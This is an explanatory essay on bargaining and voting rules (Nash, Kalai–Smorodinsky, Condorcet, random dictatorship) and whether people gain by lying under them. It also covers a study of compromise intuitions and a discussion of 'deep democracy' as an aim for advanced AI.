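Bargaining rules favour people who don't mind the fallback point. In an online discussion about what a powerful AI should aim for, one participant gave an example with two worldviews. People with the first care about suffering everywhere, while people with the second care only about their own surroundings. Compared with the status quo, option A is a gain of 2 under the first worldview and 10 under the second, and option B is a gain of 4 and 6. Nash's rule picks the option with the largest product of gains, which is B (4 × 6 = 24, compared with 2 × 10 = 20 for A).

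Now suppose the fallback point is the worst possible world, which would be terrible for the first worldview but only slightly worse than the status quo for the second. Relative to that world, A is worth 10,002 to the first worldview and 12 to the second, while B is worth 10,004 and 8. Nash's rule now chooses A. The first worldview loses influence because the worst world is so much worse for it. It gains over 10,000 units from either option, so the two extra units it would get from B hardly affect the product.

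Under Nash bargaining, a person can also do worse the more enemies they have. The participant in the 2021 discussion who proposed bargaining twice started from the problem that ordinary Nash bargaining might leave someone whom millions hate better off than dead but worse off than in a private utopia. In the earlier example, Bob's result fell from 0.28 with one enemy to 0.10 with five, because each enemy adds another factor to the product. The proposer thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would do better. With the same figures, it gives Bob about 0.30 however many enemies he has, because it depends only on the fraction of their best possible gain that people get.

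However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives more to people who could gain more. Suppose two people divide 2 units of money, and one of them can use at most 1 unit. Nash's rule gives them 1 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 1.33 to the person who could use both units and only 0.67 to the other, because the other has more modest needs.

If every agreement must be at least as good as the fallback point for everyone, a single person can block all agreements. Participants in the 2021 discussion expected that some people would have to be left out of a worldwide bargain. One participant mentioned people who, even after careful thought, would sacrifice everything for a world with no people and therefore no suffering. If the fallback point is everyone's death, they already have what they want. Under equal division, however, an owner who refuses all trades only keeps their own share, and everyone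 else can still trade.

### Whether people gain by lying

Under a Condorcet rule, people can gain by changing how they rank the options they don't like much.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | school | library | park |
| Ben | park | library | school |
| Cal | library | school | park |

The library beats the school and the park by two votes to one each. If Ann claims to prefer the park to the library, the park beats the library, the library beats the school and the school beats the park, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner. If the village then draws lots among all three, and Ann values the school at 10, the library at 2 and the park at 0, her lie raises her expected value from 2 to 4.

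Other rules share this weakness with drawing lots. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) uses a pair of rankings like these to show that every Condorcet rule for three people and three options sometimes rewards a lie. Any way of settling the circle gives at least one option some chance of winning, and someone who loves that option can gain by creating the circle with a false ranking.

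When a rule adds up people's utilities, they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ben values three options at 10, 5 and 0, and knows that only the first two have a chance of winning. If everyone's utilities are scaled to have equal range, he can double his influence by claiming to value the second at 0. If they are scaled to have equal variance, he can double it by claiming 10, 0 and 5. Defenders of equal variance argue that voters do best by being honest if everyone agrees how likely each outcome is, but voters often disagree about that.

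People can benefit from lying in bargaining too. If Ben claims to value X and Y at 7.5 and 2.5, Nash bargaining from the equal split gives him 6.13 by his true values instead of 5.63. Suppose only three residents are left in the hall. Ann likes films and concerts, Ben likes concerts, and Cal likes chess. The egalitarian rule divides the time equally between concerts and chess, so Ann enjoys herself half the time. If she claims to like only films, each activity gets a third of the time, and she enjoys two thirds of it. Aziz and colleagues prove that such lies no longer help if the group can keep people out of events they claim to dislike. Ann would then miss the concerts and enjoy only a third of the time.

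Gibbard showed that a rule must be a random dictatorship if honesty is always best for each voter and the rule never chooses an option when everyone prefers a particular other one. This assumes that there are at least three options and that nobody ranks two of them equally. The votes also can't affect anyone's chance of becoming the dictator. Sewell (2025), in *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow’s four conditions*, adds that if the rule also treats all voters alike, each must have an equal chance.

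Letting people rank options as tied doesn't help much. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) cites later proofs that the only reasonable rules under which no one gains by lying are still forms of random dictatorship. One form is random serial dictatorship, in which people take turns, in random order, narrowing the remaining options to those they like best.

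A random dictator also rules out compromise. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a favourite that is worth 10 to them and nothing to the other, and they share a second choice worth 9 to each. The lottery gives each of them 5 on average, which wastes nearly half of the 9 they could both have had for certain. The rule still passes Gibbard's test, because after the draw no change can help the loser without making the winner worse off. Ann and Ben can recover the loss by bargaining before the draw, as in the parliament of delegates, but then they may again gain by lying.

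Allowing a small chance of a bad outcome doesn't widen the choice of rules much. Brandt and colleagues consider rules under which honesty is always best, but which sometimes choose an option that is worse for everyone than another. With four options, a rule that gives such an option at most a 1% chance must be at least 96% random dictatorship.

Brandt and colleagues also find that no such rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 50% chance when there are four options, or 20% when there are ten. The rule that reaches this limit gives each option a chance in proportion to the number of others it beats. In the village, the library would have a two-thirds chance and the school one third. Those chances are worth 4.67 to Ann, and her lie would lower that to 4. But with four options and at least five people, any rule that reaches the 50% limit must sometimes give a one-third chance to an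 option that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

Sewell reports that in his experience most voters strongly dislike the random dictator. They can't check that the draw was fair, and they don't like minorities having a chance to win. He thinks only the first complaint is reasonable, and to address it he proposes that each voter submit a secret six-digit number with their vote. A computer adds the numbers and uses the sum to choose the dictator, so anyone can repeat the calculation later. If all the other voters reveal their numbers, the last voter can pick one that makes him the dictator, so at least two people must keep theirs secret.

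For public projects like the hall, Aziz and colleagues start from an earlier proof that no rule can be efficient, make honesty always best, and ensure that each of *n* people likes the result at least 1/*n* of the time. Letting each resident assign an equal share of the hall's time meets the last two conditions but can be inefficient. In simulations with small groups, it lost little efficiency. Maximizing the product of utilities is efficient and fair, but people can gain by lying, even if the group excludes them from what they claim to dislike.

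### What people consider the best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose between outcomes picked by the sum and by the Nash product. Participants imagined that a health department had three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting or travel times, lengthen lives or make medical visits cheaper. One example gave these savings per visit:

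| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. Participants had to say which proposal was the "best compromise". Some saw charts that represented the sum or the product as the area or volume of coloured blocks, some saw both kinds of chart, and some saw only the numbers.

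There were 102 participants and 216 answers to such questions in each condition. With charts, 67% to 76% of the answers agreed with the product and 11% to 18% with the sum. Without charts, 54% agreed with the product and 17% with the sum. Random guesses would agree with each a third of the time. People who saw only the chart that illustrated the sum still preferred the product.

People seem to have found the questions without charts hard. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers without charts chose it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts. The results with charts are therefore better evidence of what people think.

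Moore and colleagues also compared the product with rules that subtract a penalty for inequality or help the worst-off group first. Participants preferred the product's proposal whenever these rules selected a different one. So they weren't just choosing the most equal proposal, although the proposal with the highest sum in the example leaves one group with almost nothing. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept.

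The study can't show which rule a group should use, because the product depends on the point from which gains are measured. If each group in the example were already $100 above its fallback point, the second proposal would have the higher product as well as the higher sum. Participants also weren't dividing anything of their own, and Moore and colleagues note that people in other countries might answer differently.

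The choice between the sum and the product often makes no difference. In three existing datasets of moral judgments and dilemmas, Moore and colleagues found that the two rules gave different results in between 0.7% and about 1.5% of cases. They also put the health questions to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and its answers favoured the product too. When both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it less often than people did.

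### Bargaining or trade as an aim for AI

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, suggests "deep democracy" as an aim for very capable AI systems. This is a process that responds to everything each person values and how much they value it. John suggests that people should support it if they can't make such systems serve their own values, think it would be wrong to impose those values on everyone, or fear a destructive race if everybody tries. Unlike a majority vote, deep democracy would leave some room for even very unusual values. It would also protect against one mistaken moral theory controlling the whole future.

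A reader asked how this would work if 1% of people cared about wild animals' suffering, 49% wanted to spread nature as widely as possible and the other 50% didn't care about either. A defender of the idea favoured something like Nash bargaining, and suggested that people could spread nature without sentient animals or look after the animals that live in it. They also suggested bargaining over everything at once, so that those who care most about animals could trade concessions on other questions. If the two groups' wishes were directly opposed, and each valued only the fraction of space used in its preferred way, maximising the Nash product would fill 98% of the space with nature and leave 2% empty.

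Another reader thought the proposal was too vague to assess, because responding to everyone's values sounds good almost by definition, while any actual system has to make trade-offs. This reader also questioned whether there would be one AI whose aims somebody has to choose. Companies now sell models that millions of people use for their own purposes, and customers might not want a model that pursued a grand moral plan instead.

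The same reader argued that trade is already the main way society responds to the details of what people want. Without a world government, countries usually prefer a compromise to war, because war is so destructive. Voting may still be necessary for some decisions, and trade gives little influence to people who own little. But the reader pointed out that a society can address this lack of influence by redistributing wealth. Equal division with trade is the case where it redistributes until everyone has the same amount and then lets people trade.

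A participant described a model their team had built to try Nash bargaining on a smaller problem, in which people with different worldviews bargained over a budget. At first, the fallback point gave each side its own part of the budget to spend as it liked. Each side already had projects that suited it well, so no change could please everyone, and they made few real bargains. When the team used a neutral zero as the fallback point instead, the sides found compromises, but many would rather have had their own part of the budget.

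The defender of Nash bargaining agreed that choosing the fallback point was a problem and had not thought about it much. The defender expected that, with so many people involved, the group would have to sacrifice someone's interests or give up one of the rule's good properties. But anyone left below their fallback point has no self-interested reason to take part.
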